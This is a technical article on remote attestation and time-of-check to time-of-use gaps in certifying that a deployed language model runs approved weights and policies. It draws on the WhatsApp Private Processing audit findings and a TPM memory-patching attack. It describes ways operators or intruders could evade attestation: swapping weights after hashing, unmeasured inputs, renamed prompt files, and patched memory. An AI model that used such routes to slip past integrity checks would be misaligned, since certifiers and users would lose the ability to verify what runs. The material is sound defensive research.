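# Freshness and time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in remote attestation of AI deployments

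## What an attestation report says about a running AI system, and when it says it

Remote attestation lets a machine prove facts about its hardware and software to a distant party. The machine computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a chip inside it signs the fingerprint, and the distant party compares the signed value with one it has already approved. A bank might run this check before its systems deal with another company's server, and a network operator might run it before admitting a laptop.

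A reply from a hosted language model doesn't show the customer which model wrote it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by seeking a proof of the computation itself. Existing proof systems give a strong guarantee, but the paper reports that they can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. Its own protocol takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee, so an auditor catches cheating mainly through repeated queries. Attestation instead provides evidence about the machine and its software, and the customer trusts individual replies on that basis.

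An organisation that certifies AI services, such as an auditor or a regulator, wants to tell the public about a service in operation, but its certificate relies on a measurement taken at one moment, usually when the machine started.

### Hashes, signatures and isolated hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 384 bits long for SHA-384. Changing one byte of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A certifier who has examined a file once can therefore recognise it later by its hash. In attestation, a hash that a machine records to report later is a *measurement*, and the approved hash it has to match is a *reference value*.

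A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly these bytes. The signature doesn't prove that the message is true, since an administrator who held the key could sign the hash of the approved model and then load a different one. The key therefore has to be kept where the administrator cannot reach it. Hardware-based attestation starts from a *root of trust*, which *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) defines as one or more cryptographic values rooted in hardware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that on AMD's server processors, a small security processor on the same die derives the signing key from secrets that the factory fuses into each chip, and a chain of AMD certificates connects the key to the company.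 No measurement covers the root itself, so everyone who relies on it has to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret from an earlier generation of these chips, and an attacker with that secret can forge reports, though a patch has since closed the first step of the attack.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter in normal use. A *confidential virtual machine* is a virtual machine that runs, along with its operating system, inside a TEE. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) never holds. The processor also detects attempts to swap memory pages or replay old ones.

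The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published in 2023 as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. The *attester* is the machine that produces *evidence*, a signed statement of its measurements and other claims. The *verifier* judges the evidence and issues an *attestation result*. The *relying party* reads the result and acts on it, for instance by sending or withholding a request. One organisation can fill several roles. A certifier might run the verifier itself, or only set the reference values and audit how someone else's verifier uses them.

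### One attestation, from start-up to expiry

The deployment in this example and its numbers are invented. A company serves a language model with 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The deployment also includes a *policy bundle*, the versioned files that govern the model's behaviour, such as its system prompt, filters, tool permissions and routing rules. Eight replicas, each in its own confidential virtual machine, share the traffic behind one public address. The verifier's attestation results expire after one hour, and a client's connection may stay open for up to 30 minutes.

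Replica 5 starts on Monday at 09:00. While the host loads the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, the security processor updates a running hash called the launch digest. For an ordinary page $i$ the rule is, in simplified form,

$$D_i = \text{SHA-384}(D_{i-1},\ h_i,\ a_i,\ t_i,\ p_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the hash of the page's contents, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $p_i$ its access permissions. Because each step takes in the digest before it, the final value depends on every byte of these pages and on the order of loading. In a typical launch, according to Asad and colleagues, the digest covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It leaves out disks that the machine mounts later, code that it downloads, and anything that changes while it runs.

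So the launch digest doesn't cover the 140 GB of weights. One remedy is to have software that the digest does cover measure them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service in which a start-up loader inside the attested configuration checks the separately downloaded weights, tokenizer and settings against expected digests, and only then lets the serving software load the model. The launch digest identifies the loader, whose check covers the weights. Suppose replica 5's loader checks the policy bundle in the same way and finishes at 09:10.

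On Thursday at 14:00 the replica needs a new attestation result. The verifier sends it a *nonce*, an unpredictable number, as a challenge. The replica requests a report from the security processor and may add 64 bytes of its choice. Since 64 bytes hold very little, it writes the nonce and the loader's digests into a longer document, hashes the document, and submits the hash with the request. The security processor returns a signed report of about one kilobyte.

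The verifier now follows the certificates back to AMD's root, of which it should keep its own copy, and checks that nobody has revoked them. It checks the signature. Only then does it turn to the contents: whether the launch digest equals the reference value, whether debugging is off, whether the firmware is recent enough, whether the 64 bytes match the document and the document contains the right nonce and the approved digests. If everything fits, it signs a result that expires at 15:00. The replica keeps this result and shows it to clients, an arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport. (In the alternative, which they liken to an employer's background check, the client receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier.)

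At 14:40 a client's software accepts the result and opens a connection. At 14:55 it sends a request over that connection. The IETF document names each of these moments.

| Event | What happens on replica 5 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Value generated | The security processor completes the launch digest; the loader hashes weights and policy bundle | Monday 09:00 and 09:10 |
| Evidence generated | The security processor signs the report | Thursday 14:00 |
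| Result generated | The verifier signs its judgement | Thursday 14:00, seconds later |
| Result appraised | The client accepts the judgement | Thursday 14:40 |
| Operation performed | The client sends a request | Thursday 14:55 |
| Result expired | The verifier's judgement lapses | Thursday 15:00 |

When the request goes out, both signatures are 55 minutes old, but the weights' digest is 77 hours and 45 minutes old. The digest's age is its *claim age*, the time since the machine measured the value it reports, and it can't be determined from the signature dates. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may store boot-time values and sign them much later, once it has a network connection and a nonce. They make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh when it signs. That is a fair rule for a protocol, but it is little help to a certifier who doubts the signer.

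A single report can contain claims of different ages. AMD's newest report format includes the launch digest, which is fixed at launch, and the firmware version running when the report is signed. It also has two lists of active security mitigations, one from launch and one from the time of the report. A reader therefore has to check the age of each field separately.

### Four questions that one valid signature can blur

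Suppose that on Wednesday an engineer edits the system prompt file on the virtual machine's writable disk on replica 5, and the serving software rereads it. The loader ran on Monday and does not run again, so Thursday's evidence still contains Monday's digest of the policy bundle. The verifier finds a match, and the client receives answers generated under a prompt that nobody approved, even though the signatures are genuine and the nonce is correct. To diagnose the failure, it helps to separate four questions: whether the signature is recent, whether the measured value is recent, whether the evidence comes from the server in use, and whether anything has changed since the measurement.

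The verifier can use a nonce to check that the signature is recent, because nobody could have signed the number before the verifier chose it. Trustworthy clocks, or identifiers broadcast to all parties at intervals, also make this check possible. In the Wednesday case, the signature is recent. Without this check, the company could keep presenting evidence from a machine it scrapped last spring.

The nonce does not show how old the measured value is. Birkholz and colleagues say that from a nonce alone, the verifier can learn when the machine signed its claims, but not how long before that the claims were created. The answer would be yes only if Replica 5 read and hashed the files again on Thursday.

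A fresh attestation report can come from a different server than the one handling a request. If eight replicas share an address, a fresh report from replica 5 proves nothing about a request that the load balancer sends to replica 7. A dishonest company could also mount a relay attack, using one compliant machine to produce evidence and another to serve customers. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023), a protocol design for very small devices, lists the freshness of a result and its binding to a particular attester as separate security requirements. Its freshness requirement concerns whether the result belongs to a particular run of the protocol, so a result could satisfy it even if the value inside were days old.

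Even a recent attestation report cannot show whether the system changed after the measurement. A machine can hash every file at 14:00:00, sign at 14:00:01 and load other files at 14:00:02. Birkholz and colleagues concede that this kind of race condition is always possible, and aim only to narrow the interval to something the relying party will accept. Engineers call the interval between measuring a state and relying on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, or TOCTOU gap. Its length matters only to the extent that the state can change during it. The 77-hour-old digest would still be accurate on Thursday if nothing on replica 5 could alter the weights or the bundle after Monday. But if an administrator can rewrite them at will, even a one-minute-old digest offers little protection.

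Similar gaps exist in ordinary model serving, outside any TEE. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a design for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The platform verifies the model files once, at initialisation, after which they stay on a storage volume that several containers share. The paper acknowledges that a malicious neighbouring container, or an operator with permission to run commands there, could change the files after the check. Mounting the volume read-only for the model server makes this harder but does not rule it out, and the paper leaves repeated checking to future work.

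Loose definitions add to the confusion about when an attestation applies. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* describes remote attestation, in the present tense, as cryptographic proof that the executing software is genuine and untampered. Asad and colleagues are stricter, noting that an attestation does not prove that nobody has compromised the virtual machine since its launch. Judging by *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, by Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), the stricter wording fits current practice better. They distinguish four levels that an attestation can reach: the processor, the platform firmware, the operating system kernel, and the remaining software with its applications. In their most basic form, they write, deployed attestations concentrate on the processor and firmware and give assurance only about the initial launch state, although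 a full virtual machine keeps loading drivers and programs after that. Newer techniques also measure higher levels, in some cases including selected applications. An AI model and its policy files are in the top level, where coverage is weakest.

### The claim a certifier wants to make

The claim is that *this service, now, runs the approved weights under the approved policies.*

"This service" means whatever answers at the public address, including all eight replicas and any machine the company adds later. "Now" is the time of the request. "Runs" refers to the model that generates the reply, so having the correct file on disk is not enough. "Approved" means byte-for-byte identical to what the certifier examined, so any fine-tune, harmless or malicious, makes the claim false, as does a copy of the weights at lower numerical precision.

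Some notation shows how far this lies from the evidence. Let $s$ be the server that answers a request at time $t$, let $W(s,t)$ and $P(s,t)$ be the weights and the policy bundle in force there, and let $W^*$ and $P^*$ be the approved versions. The certifier wants

$$W(s,t) = W^* \quad \text{and} \quad P(s,t) = P^* \quad \text{for every request.}$$

The evidence indicates that, at an earlier time $t_0$, certain files on some server $s'$ had the same hashes as $W^*$ and $P^*$. To get from there to the claim, the certifier has to establish that $s'$ and $s$ are the same machine, that the model uses the files with those hashes, and that nothing altered them between $t_0$ and $t$. A recent signature shows that $s'$ could still sign a short while ago, but by itself it establishes none of these three things.

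By design, the claim also does not cover quality. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a comparable check for a funding agency that scores grant proposals with a language model. An independent verifier compares the machine's measurements with a published manifest of approved hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the runtime software. A match shows that the agency used the model and rubric it had declared, which an unsuccessful applicant might reasonably want to know before disputing the scoring itself. Bicakci stresses that a match does not show whether the model scores fairly or well.

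*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. It credits attestation with the special strength that people who modify a model's weights cannot deploy the modified model in the same attested environment without the attestation or an evaluation reflecting the change. For attestation, this holds if the measurement includes the weights and takes place after the modification. Replica 5's measurement includes the weights, but if an engineer replaced them on Wednesday, the replica would still pass on Thursday because the measurement would predate the change.

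### Who could make the claim false

An engineer can misconfigure a deployment accidentally, for example by rolling out last month's filter settings or updating only six of eight replicas to the new weights. Bicakci treats accidental misconfiguration and deliberate substitution as one threat, and any check that covers the changed file will catch both. Accidents are easier to catch because the engineer does nothing to hide the change from the next measurement.

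An intruder can get into a running replica through a flaw in the serving software. Attestation identifies the code that the machine loaded, but does not show that the code is free of flaws. A new report after the break-in does not help much either, because the launch digest is fixed at launch and the break-in does not change it.

The hardware's protection is strongest against the cloud host. SEV-SNP's designers assume that the hypervisor is hostile and can pause the virtual machine, copy its encrypted memory and rearrange its pages. They aim to keep it from reading the memory's contents or changing them unnoticed, though it can still switch the machine off. The protection is weaker against physical attacks. The designers assume that whoever houses the hardware won't attack it invasively, but Asad and colleagues note that this is usually the same company that runs the untrusted hypervisor.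 They cite three recent demonstrations of attacks that tap the memory bus or give the processor false information about memory addresses.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the AI service, is the hardest case because TEEs are designed to protect the owner of a virtual machine from the host underneath it. Here the certifier suspects the owner, but SEV-SNP's threat model explicitly trusts the workload's own code. Attesting against an owner is not a new idea. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to modify the part that produces evidence or extract its keys, and they mention mobile phones. But a phone's owner did not write its operating system, whereas the operator of an AI service builds the software image, holds the administrator passwords, and controls which machines receive the certifier's and customers' requests. The operator may also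 keep the list of reference values, which Bicakci considers a conflict of interest. He would prefer independent custody.

The certifier cannot begin without the operator's cooperation. Ansari found that, as of September 2026, none of four large vendors (Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) offered attested inference through its API, although Amazon and Google rent out the underlying technology. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology. Bicakci describes such a service on Microsoft's Azure, which was outside Ansari's sample.

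Attestation still constrains a dishonest operator if the approved image has no administrator login and no way of accepting new files. The operator is then outside the virtual machine, much as the cloud host is, and can change something only by launching a different image with a different digest. The certifier has to read the image to find out whether it is closed in this way, because the digest doesn't show it. An operator that also owns the building can mount physical attacks too. Ansari observes that most writing on these mechanisms tacitly assumes a cooperative deployer, and drops that assumption. Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms as inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and none as adequate. TEE attestation is one of the three rated as partial, because such a deployer might compromise the manufacturer's keys and because vendors do not yet offer it.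 These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a commercial operator that wants to save money by running a cheaper model is a much weaker opponent than a state.

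## Deciding what must be measured to identify the weights and policies

Attestation covers only what a system's designers chose to measure, so a certifier must first list everything that could change the model or its policies. A security review of WhatsApp's Private Processing showed that designers can easily leave something off that list.

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end so that Meta's servers can't read them, but a feature such as message summaries needs a language model on a server to read the messages. Meta runs that model in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs attached. In *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, gains access to the messages users send to the system.

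Before launching WhatsApp Private Processing, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent twelve engineer-weeks on the assessment in February 2025: two on the design, six on the infrastructure, and four on the application code and virtual machine images. They had the source code and access to deployed machines, and they ran the virtual machines under both genuine and modified hypervisors. They considered attacks by Meta's own engineers, among others. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers.

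They reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. By the final report in August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight left open were all of low or informational severity. A parallel review, described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), took 115 person-days.

Trail of Bits' consultants were asking whether an insider could read messages, which is not the question a certifier of weights and policies asks. Their findings about measurement still apply, because an insider who can run their own code inside an attested virtual machine can replace the weights as well as copy the messages. The findings come from one system before its launch, so they can't show how common such flaws are. In its later account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the firm predicts that other deployments will probably repeat them. It sells security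 reviews and so has some interest in that prediction, but the flaws below do arise from ordinary features of servers and of Linux.

### From the processor to the guest image

The lowest layer is the processor and its firmware. AMD's signing key depends on both the chip and the firmware's patch level. Firmware at one level can derive the keys for older levels but not for newer ones, and AMD's certificate for each key states the level. A client therefore receives the patch level twice, once in the report that the firmware fills in and once in the certificate that AMD signs.

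Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's client checked only the report (finding 8). An attacker who had taken over an old, flawed version of the firmware could have made it report the newest patch level, and the client would have accepted it. The client now compares the version numbers in the report with those in the certificate, and according to Trail of Bits it enforces minimum levels set in its source code. A certifier should do the same, and treat a patch level that appears only in the report as self-reported by the firmware.

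The next layer is the guest image, which the launch digest identifies. The host can also influence a virtual machine through inputs outside its initial memory, and these do not affect the digest. One such input is the set of ACPI tables, in which the hypervisor describes the available hardware to the guest's operating system. The tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs while setting up its devices, and these programs can read and write memory. Hess and colleagues confirmed the danger by supplying a table that wrote a marker value to a chosen address inside the guest (finding 17).

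Meta replaced the bootloader with one that builds on the open-source Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected hash of the table, and the bootloader checks the table it receives against that hash. If an insider alters the table, the check fails, and if they alter the expected hash, the launch digest changes. The example deployment's loader uses the same method to cover the weights.

Some inputs don't suit hashing. At start-up, WhatsApp's virtual machines mount a small disk image from the host that contains configuration files, certificates and other data. No measurement covered this image. One of its files set environment variables for a start-up service, and on Linux certain variables can make a program load additional code. An insider who could edit the image could have run code with full privileges inside the virtual machine while attestation continued to succeed (finding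 13).

Here Meta restricted the input instead of measuring it. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values are limited to 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. This is reasonable for values that differ between machines, such as a network address, because hashing them would give every replica a different measurement.

The restriction makes more work for a certifier, though. WhatsApp's rule is meant to stop code injection, but a value can pass it and still change a policy. If an AI service has a variable that controls its output filter, the value "off" would pass because it contains only permitted characters. The certifier therefore needs a list of permitted values for that variable as well as a rule about characters.

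### Reference values that outsiders cannot rebuild

Even when the launch digest covers every input, a match doesn't show what the image does, so the certifier has to connect the digest to source code that somebody has read. The cleanest way is a *reproducible build*, in which an independent party compiles the published source and gets a byte-for-byte identical image, and therefore the same digest.

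WhatsApp's images did not allow this (finding 18). At the time of the review, Meta's staff compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. The rest of the image combined public Linux packages with programs Meta had compiled itself. Hess and colleagues rated the problem high severity because a single developer could have changed one of these components without a colleague's review or a lasting record. The change would have produced a new launch digest, but Meta approves a new digest with every legitimate update, so the developer could have included the change in one of those updates.

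Their example is a bootloader that compares only the first few bytes of each hash. It would pass every ordinary test but accept a file constructed to match those bytes. Every later check depends on the bootloader, so the hashes of the kernel and everything above it would be unreliable, even though the evidence would still match the published reference.

Meta has since automated its builds, recorded where each component comes from and published more of the source. Hess and colleagues still list the finding as only partly resolved, because outsiders cannot rebuild the complete image and so cannot get full assurance from the source code alone. Public cloud customers have the same problem if the provider supplies the virtual machine's firmware without its source. They can see that the measurement hasn't changed, but they can't derive the value themselves.

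A certifier can check more than the public can because it can ask for confidential access. Hess and colleagues recommend that each published image correspond to one recorded state of the source, with all relevant material included, so that contracted reviewers can audit it. A certifier with that material could run the build on its own machines and compare digests. If the digests differ, the certifier has to find out why before adopting the operator's digest as a reference value. Timestamps and file ordering often cause harmless differences, but an unexplained difference could also come from the altered bootloader.

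### Applications and the GPU

Application software can be part of the measured image or be loaded separately. Meta was considering loading each application separately, in its own container. A software agent inside the virtual machine would measure the containers and add the results to the evidence. Teams could then update an application without rebuilding the base image.

Hess and colleagues warned that this would weaken the evidence. An attacker who took over a container, broke out of it and gained control of the virtual machine could produce reports with false container measurements. The hardware signature covers the agent's code as it was at launch, and the container list is reliable only while that code is still in control. Measurements by the example deployment's loader have the same limit, because any layer above the launch digest is reliable only if the software beneath it reports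 accurately and has not been compromised.

The GPU needs separate evidence because the processor's report does not cover it. Hess and colleagues write that in NVIDIA's attestation, the verifier checks a certificate that identifies the device, confirms that the certificate has not expired or been revoked, and compares measurements from the GPU with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. They say this evidence shows that the device is genuine, that its firmware is authentic and that confidential computing is on.

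A match with NVIDIA's reference values can't show which weights are in the GPU's memory, because NVIDIA can publish the expected values for its own firmware but can't know which weights a certifier approved. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) handles the two separately, collecting GPU attestation from NVIDIA's service and hashing the weights in software.

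The certifier still needs GPU evidence, since the weights are in GPU memory whenever the model is running. Meta's design documents called for one virtual machine to verify the GPU reports of the others. Hess and colleagues found that the virtual machines in the deployed system turned on confidential mode but neither generated nor checked GPU evidence (finding 28), so a counterfeit device could have passed for a protected GPU. The virtual machines now check reports from the GPUs and the switches that link them before the main service starts.

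### The gap between hashing the weights and loading them

Neither the launch digest nor the GPU's evidence covers the weights, so measured code has to hash them. Hashing the files before loading the model leaves a gap if the software reads them twice. On replica 5, the loader reads 140 GB of files from a disk, hashes them and compares the results with the approved values. The serving software then reads the same files again to load the model. Because the host supplies the disk, a dishonest host could return the approved bytes for the first read and different bytes for the second.

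The operating system sometimes prevents this by accident. It keeps copies of recently read files in memory, which the TEE protects, and the second read may come from there. But it discards these copies when memory runs short, which is likely with 140 GB of weights, so a certifier shouldn't rely on them. If the copies are gone, the loader can work correctly and produce an accurate digest of the bytes it read, while the model runs on different bytes.

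One remedy is to read the files only once. The loader copies the weights into protected memory, hashes that copy, and passes the same copy to the serving software. A machine without 140 GB of memory to spare can load one file at a time, checking each in memory against its approved hash before transferring it to the GPU. The operator has to modify the serving software to accept weights from memory and never reread them from disk.

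The other remedy is to check each part of the data at the moment of use, against a digest fixed in advance. A single hash over 140 GB is no help here, since checking any part of it would mean reading everything again. A *Merkle tree* solves the problem by hashing small blocks and then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four blocks $b_1$ to $b_4$ and a hash function $H$, the root is

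$$r = H\big(H(H(b_1), H(b_2)),\ H(H(b_3), H(b_4))\big).$$

To check $b_3$, a program hashes it, combines the result with the stored value of $H(b_4)$, combines that with the stored value of $H(H(b_1), H(b_2))$, and compares the result with $r$. It doesn't need the other blocks, and it doesn't have to trust the stored values, because a false one would produce a different root. If the company divides its 140 GB into 4 MB blocks, it gets 35,000 of them, and checking any one takes 16 stored hashes, or 512 bytes with a 256-bit hash function. The measured image needs to contain only the root.

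For a language model, "on access" in practice means "while loading". A conventional 70-billion-parameter model uses nearly all its weights for every token it generates, so the serving software keeps them in GPU memory and doesn't need to read them from disk again until it restarts. The tree therefore checks the weights whenever they are loaded from disk into protected memory, including after a restart, but doesn't check the copy in GPU memory after that.

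### Testing a claim that no gap exists

Duddu and He designed their Trusted Model Environment so that several parties can ask a language model about documents they won't show one another. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The measured code hashes the weights once at start-up, and the system reuses that digest in all later attestations, including the proofs it attaches to individual replies.

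The hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If those models used two bytes per parameter and the time grows in proportion to size, hashing replica 5's 140 GB would take eight to ten minutes. Duddu and He computed one hash over all the weights. A Merkle tree could be faster because several processor cores can hash different blocks at once. Even then, hashing again for every question would be too slow, as the same models answered a question in two to three seconds.

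Duddu and He state that committing memory-mapped data (files that a program reads as though they were already in memory) creates no TOCTOU gap. They argue that the system hashes the copy in protected memory, and checks data too large to stay in memory against the committed digest on each access. These are the two remedies described above. The argument is sound against a dishonest host, because the host cannot alter protected memory and any substitution on the disk would fail the check.

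But they make the claim about the parties' private inputs, such as a document under analysis, and a certifier can't simply extend it to the weights. They don't specify whether the code hashes the weight file on disk, the copy in the processor's memory, or the copy on the GPU. If the code hashes the file and the serving software then reads it again, the file could change between the two reads, which is the original gap. Anyone implementing the design would have to settle which copy to hash.

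The claim also depends on who the attacker is. Duddu and He distrust all software outside the TEE and trust the code inside it, which is sensible when the parties fear the server's owner and have all approved the code. A certifier who suspects the operator can't assume the code inside is trustworthy. An operator who can log in to the virtual machine, or who has built a model-swapping function into the serving software, can change the weights in protected memory after they are hashed, without the host's help. The start-up digest would then be out of date, as it was after the Wednesday edit on replica 5.

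Duddu and He measured accuracy, leaks of private information and overhead, but they supported verifiability only by arguing from the design. They did not report any attempt to substitute weights or inputs after the measurement. The "no gap" claim is best read as a correct argument about inputs and an outside attacker. For the weights, it covers the period up to loading, provided that the code hashes the copy it loads. After loading, the certifier needs some other assurance that nothing inside the virtual machine can change the weights.

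### What else decides which model runs

A correct hash of the main weights file may not fully identify the model. Many operators modify a model with an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that the serving software combines with the original ones. In Duddu and He's system, the adapter makes the model less likely to reveal private information, and they include it in the hash. A certifier who measured only the 140 GB main file would not detect that an operator had added or removed an adapter.

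Some serving software can also convert weights to a lower precision while loading them, which saves memory and money. The file on disk and its hash stay the same, but the model being served is no longer the approved $W^*$. The certifier therefore has to measure the setting that controls the conversion, along with the tokenizer and the file that describes the model's architecture.

The format of the weights file matters too. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's servers loaded weights from Python "pickle" files, which can contain executable code as well as numbers (finding 15). Code hidden in such a file would run when the model loaded. The hash would reveal a later substitution, but the certifier's reviewers would have to find any hidden code in the approved copy themselves, and they are unlikely to read a weights file as they would read a program. Meta moved to serving software that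 does not load this format. A certifier could refuse to approve weights in any format that permits code.

Finally, a failed check must prevent the service from starting. WhatsApp's virtual machines compared the hashes of model files and prompts with published values at start-up. When Hess and colleagues altered one of the files, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service still started (finding 23). The service ran after the check but did not depend on its success. An operator or certifier who tested only with correct files would not have found this flaw. Meta corrected it, and a retest showed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

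### Where the policies are

The policy bundle is small compared with the weights and takes almost no time to hash, but its parts are often in different places. Some are fixed in the guest image, such as a filter hard-coded in the serving software, and the launch digest is enough to identify those.

Operators change prompts and filter rules often, so they prefer to keep them out of the image to avoid rebuilding it each time. These parts arrive at start-up, and the loader has to hash them just as it hashes the weights. NCC Group notes that in WhatsApp's system, a public log maintained by Cloudflare contains hashes of both the prompts and the virtual machine images. The prompts stay private, and outside reviewers inspect them under confidentiality agreements. A certifier can likewise publish a hash of a policy file without publishing the file.

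The hash must cover file names as well as contents. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's digest for a folder left the names out (finding 19). It was a hash of the files' individual hashes, arranged in alphabetical order of file name. In their example, a folder holds one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. An insider could rename the files, keeping their order, so that the service used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, and the digest would not change.

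They rated this as low severity, and Meta has not fixed it, replying that these files cannot introduce unmeasured code and that internal controls limit the risk. That may be a fair answer where the concern is the secrecy of messages. Someone certifying policies would have to rate the flaw higher, because a permissive filter file the operator intended for internal testing could replace the public one. Hess and colleagues propose packing the folder into a single archive that preserves names and structure, then hashing the archive.

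Some policies are enforced on a different machine from the one that runs the main model. WhatsApp uses three kinds of virtual machine: an orchestrator that receives requests, a predictor that runs the language model, and an output guard that runs a second model to check the replies. A user's phone verifies only the orchestrator, which verifies the other two. Evidence from the predictor alone could be valid even if the output guard used the wrong model or was missing. When a filter is itself a model, as it is here and in Duddu and He's system, its weights need the same measurements as the main model's, including the check on how they load.

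With this arrangement the phone needs only one check, but the result depends on the orchestrator's code doing its own checks properly. A certifier would have to read that code. It would also want the orchestrator to reject any machine that isn't the type it requested, since a genuine, approved predictor could otherwise be accepted in place of an output guard. Hess and colleagues still recommended adding such a requirement after Meta's fixes.

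Ordinary AI services often put a gateway in front of the model to add the system prompt, remove forbidden content or send some requests to a cheaper model. If the gateway runs outside any TEE, no evidence from a replica can cover what it does. The operator can move these functions into the replica, or put the gateway in its own confidential virtual machine and have it verify the replicas, much as WhatsApp's orchestrator does. Otherwise the certifier has to leave those policies out of the certificate. A simple load balancer that forwards encrypted traffic it cannot read is less of a concern, because it can choose which replica answers but cannot rewrite the prompt.

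Tool permissions raise a similar problem. A measured file can show that the model is allowed to call a certain search service, but not what the service returns, which the company running it can change at any time.

### A measurement list for the example deployment

Suppose the company's gateway reads requests and applies the routing rules, while each replica applies the system prompt, the filters and the tool permissions. The company then needs the following measurements and restrictions.

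| Item | How the deployment measures or restricts it | Source of the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Signed hardware report, with the patch level confirmed by AMD's certificate | Minimum levels from AMD's security notices |
| Guest firmware, kernel, initial file system, command line and loader | Launch digest | The certifier's own build from source it has reviewed |
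| Hardware description tables | The bootloader compares them with a hash in the measured image | The same build |
| System disk with the serving software | The kernel checks each block against a Merkle root on the measured command line | The same build |
| Settings from the host | Measured code accepts only listed names and permitted values | A list that the certifier approves |
| GPUs | The loader checks identity, firmware and confidential mode before it releases any weights | NVIDIA's reference values |
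| Weights, adapters, tokenizer and model settings, including precision | The loader hashes the copy that it passes to the serving software | Hashes of the files that the certifier examined |
| Filter models | The same procedure as for the main weights | Hashes of the files that the certifier examined |
| System prompt, filter rules and tool permissions | The loader hashes one archive, including file names | Hash of the approved policy bundle |
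| Gateway and routing rules | A separate confidential virtual machine, with its own launch digest and its own hash of the rules | The certifier's build and the approved rules |

The certifier should also test that the checks catch deliberate changes. It can alter one byte of each file, supply a setting that is not on the list, and attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off. After each change, it should confirm that the replica does not start or that the verifier rejects its evidence.

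## Preventing or recording changes made after the measurement

A replica that refuses to start unless every file matches can still change an hour later without changing its start-up measurements. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on ordinary PCs with a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a chip that holds signing keys and a small set of registers. Software hashes each program just before loading it and adds the hash to a register, and the chip signs the register's value when a verifier requests it. The signed value describes the program as it was when hashed, even if the chip signs it days later.

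For their demonstration, they wrote a small login program. After the PC had loaded and measured it, they changed one byte of the program in memory from 0x74 to 0x75. On these processors, that turns "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal", so the program accepted any wrong password. The register still held the hash of the unmodified program. When they removed their attack code, the original byte came back, so a later measurement of the memory would not have detected the change either.

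The attack assumes a flaw in the kernel that lets an intruder change *page tables*, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. Bratus and colleagues exploited this in three ways. The attacking program could gain write access to the memory holding the victim's code without changing the victim's page tables. It could point the victim's addresses at different memory, so that the measured code stayed intact but no longer ran. Or it could switch the victim's code from read-only to writable. An intruder on replica 5 could use any of these methods to reverse one comparison in the output filter, which would then pass replies it should block.

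### An alarm on measured memory

Bratus and colleagues wanted the processor's memory hardware to send an alert when measured memory changed. They couldn't easily redesign a processor, so they simulated this with the Xen hypervisor, which every page-table change on a Xen system passes through. When a program starts, their modified kernel gives Xen a list of the page-table entries that map the program's code and the physical memory that holds it. If anything later tries to redirect those entries or make that memory writable, Xen alerts a privileged virtual machine, which extends the TPM register with a random number so that it no longer matches any reference value.

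They also considered hashing the memory again after every change, which would let the verifier see what the program had become. With the random number, the verifier learns only that something changed, but the system has to add the number only once. The prototype detected all three attacks, and they describe its overhead as almost negligible.

The prototype detects only the kinds of change its designers chose to watch for. An attacker can send crafted input that makes unchanged code do the wrong thing, and the prototype won't detect it. It also doesn't cover devices that write to memory directly, bypassing the page tables. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor is assumed to be hostile, so it can't be relied on to do the monitoring. The monitor would have to run inside the virtual machine, in a layer that the guest's operating system can't alter.

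### What an attacker needs to dodge a second look

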